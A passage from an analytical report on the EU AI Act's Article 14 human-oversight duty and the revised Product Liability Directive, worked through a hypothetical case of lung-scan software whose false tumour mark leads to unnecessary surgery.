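On a strict reading, it may not, because the basic duty to make effective oversight possible has no exception for difficult systems. The words "when technically feasible" apply only to measures built into the system. If none of those is feasible, the only option left is for the provider to find measures for the deployer to take. Article 14 also presents oversight as especially important where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, which suggests that other safeguards can't replace it.

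On a lenient reading of the Act, strong safeguards elsewhere can make up for weak oversight. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and providers must enable overseers only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that a little oversight is enough if testing and built-in limits have made harm very unlikely. This reading also avoids the odd result of banning a very fast controller that hard limits make safe, which would follow if a person had to catch each error as it happened.

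Much depends on whether someone can oversee a system effectively without being able to judge its individual outputs. A hospital could check every month how many of the software's findings later proved correct, and switch it off if the share fell from nine in ten to seven in ten. That would fit the duty to watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", since a mistake within the known error rate may not count as any of these. But the overseer must also be able to override the output "in any particular situation", and she can't know when to use that power if she can't tell which findings are wrong.

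The strict reading fits the text better when a system allows no useful oversight, because proportionality affects how much oversight the Act requires, not whether it requires any. But someone can usually track a system's error rate and stop using it, so courts and regulators will more often have to decide whether this is enough.

Researchers have not settled what "effective" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. If these assumptions are often false for agents, the strict reading would keep many agents out of high-risk work.

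The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing technical standards that may help. *Regulating AI Agents* expected them in the last quarter of 2026. It also reports that the guidance on accuracy describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum. A similar standard for oversight might specify how providers should measure the share of errors that overseers catch, but not how large that share must be.

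Providers don't need a regulator's approval before they sell a high-risk system, and most assess their own compliance. The provider will therefore usually decide first which reading of Article 14 to follow, and any disagreement from an authority may come only after the system is in use.

### When is a product defective?

The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a directive from 1985. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

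The directive treats software as a product, avoiding the uncertainty in American law about whether it is one. Software here includes AI systems, as the law firm Matheson explains in its guide *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. If an AI system wrongly rejects someone's loan application, she can't use the directive to claim the money she lost.

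A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The word "entitled" makes this a legal standard, so courts consider more than what people actually expected. European courts have sometimes found that people could reasonably expect a product to be safer than its accident statistics showed. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it keeps learning after it is sold. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

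Foreseeable use includes some foreseeable mistakes, and an overseer's lapse of attention is probably one of them. European makers are expected to design against such mistakes where they can, and otherwise to give detailed instructions.

Legal scholars have criticised this test because the public may expect too much or too little of AI. They also disagree about whether a court may weigh a design's drawbacks against its benefits, though some national courts have done so. If a court does, a claimant may want to offer evidence of a safer design, as in many American states, but the directive doesn't require it. Some scholars would judge an AI system by its average performance, not by a single failure. On that view, a manufacturer could avoid liability to a patient harmed by its software if the software makes few mistakes overall.

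Safety laws such as the AI Act can make a claim easier to prove. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product is defective. Article 14 appears to be such a requirement, because it is intended to reduce risks to health and safety. But a maker that follows every safety rule can still lose, because people may be entitled to expect more safety than the rules require.

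### Which countries have adopted the directive?

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The list does not include Germany among the finished countries, but Germany published its new law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), so at least three had finished.

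In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson. The delays matter because a directive binds member states, and an injured person generally can't rely on it directly against a private company.

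National versions also differ. Under the directive, a claimant can get help proving her case if she faces "excessive difficulties", but Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive". The change favours claimants, and companies may challenge it because the directive generally forbids national rules that are more or less strict than its own.

### A diagnostic error that nobody could catch

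Suppose a German hospital buys new diagnostic software in 2029, when both laws apply. The software marks possible tumours in lung scans, including some that no radiologist can see. Nine in ten of those marks are right, so the hospital acts on them. In one patient, the software marks a spot too deep for a biopsy. The radiologist sees nothing there but has no grounds for overruling the software, and a surgeon removes part of the lung. The tissue turns out to be healthy, and the operation leaves the patient permanently short of breath.

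She can sue the maker under the directive. The hospital neither made nor modified the software, so a claim against it would depend on ordinary national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in national law but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, as Micallef Grimaud recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

The patient must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The laboratory report and a record of the software's mark would probably be enough. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as error rates and any tests of whether doctors notice mistakes, while protecting the maker's trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the software is defective.

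In Germany, the court can also order third parties to disclose evidence, and these could include the hospital or the supplier of the underlying model. According to A&O Shearman, the maker may have to compile existing information into a new document, but that won't help much if the maker never tested whether doctors notice the errors.

Next, the patient has to show that the software is defective, and she could try several presumptions:

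- **A broken safety rule.** She could argue that the software violates Article 14 because nobody could check the mark. The maker would reply that the hospital could track the software's record and stop using it. The court would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.
- **An obvious malfunction.** This would probably fail, as it might in America, because the software has a known error rate.
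- **Excessive difficulty.** The court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The software's complexity helps her meet only the first condition.

The last presumption may be less useful than it sounds. Both sides might agree on how the software works and how often it errs but still disagree about how much safety the patient was entitled to expect, which technical evidence can't settle.

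If no presumption applies, she has to argue the point directly. She could say that a patient is entitled to expect that someone can check a finding before a surgeon removes part of her lung. The maker could answer that 900 of every 1,000 such marks identify tumours that doctors would have missed. A court that looked at average performance would probably side with the maker, unless many of those tumours were harmless. The maker's presentation would matter too, because software that displays "tumour detected" creates a different expectation from software that warns that one in ten such marks is wrong.

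Proving the cause should be easier. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. Needless surgery, for example, is typical of a false mark. But the maker can try to rebut this presumption. If the defect is that nobody can check the software, the maker might argue that no possible version would have let a doctor prevent the operation. The patient could answer that the maker should not have sold the software for this use, and that without it no surgeon would have operated.

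The maker could also use the state-of-knowledge defence, which would require it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence doesn't cover a flaw that the maker knew about but couldn't fix, so it would fail if the maker knew that one mark in ten was wrong and that doctors couldn't tell which.

The defence might succeed if a previously unknown lung disease had produced the same pattern as a tumour. But software remains under the maker's control as long as the maker can update it, so discoveries made after the sale may also count. Member states can also restrict the defence, as Hungary has done for medicines.

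Blaming the hospital wouldn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. If her losses are €400,000 and the hospital is 70 per cent to blame, she can still collect the full amount from the maker, which can then try to recover some of it from the hospital under national law. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla had to pay only for its share of the fault. A European court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, as a driver who stopped watching the road might be.

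The table compares her position with that of a patient in an American state that requires an alternative design.

| Issue | European Union | State requiring an alternative design |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a safer design | Useful but not required | Usually required |
| No practicable design is safer | She can still win if the software falls short of the safety she was entitled to expect | She would probably lose |
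| The hospital was partly at fault | The maker owes her the full amount | In many states, the maker owes only its share |

American and European rulings on whether the software was defective would differ most clearly if no feasible change could have reduced the risk. If the software could have withheld marks that no biopsy could confirm, she could present that restriction as an alternative design in America and as evidence of a defect in Europe.

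The date of sale matters too. If the hospital had bought the software in 2027, the directive would have applied but Article 14 probably would not. She would have had to rely on another safety rule, such as one for medical devices, or argue directly that the software was less safe than she was entitled to expect.

### Does the law ask for an ability people lack?

Some critics think the AI Act depends on human oversight that people can't provide. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the EU relies on this oversight to reduce risks without evidence that it works. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner warns that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

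The requirement about automation bias seems especially open to this criticism. The provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, and the experiments described earlier suggest that people who know an AI system can be wrong still accept many of its mistakes.

The best reply is that Article 14 places the main duty on the provider, who must design a system that people can oversee. If a building code requires that people be able to open the fire doors, and the doors are too heavy for most people, the builder has to fit lighter ones. Similarly, if people can't stay alert while watching a system for hours, the provider should design one that doesn't need such watching. Evidence of human limits therefore helps show what a compliant design requires.

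This is a fair reading of Article 14, but the duty will have little effect unless someone tests designs on realistic overseers. Otherwise a provider could add a warning about automation bias and a stop button, then declare the system compliant. A test with deliberately planted errors would show how well oversight worked, though a regulator would still have to decide what detection rate was enough.

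The reply also assumes that a better design exists. A builder can always fit a lighter door, but there may be no design of the software that detects the tumours doctors miss and also lets someone check its findings. In that case, the provider would have to give up that use of the software on the strict reading of Article 14, while on the lenient reading hospitals could keep using it with safeguards that don't depend on anyone recognising a wrong mark.
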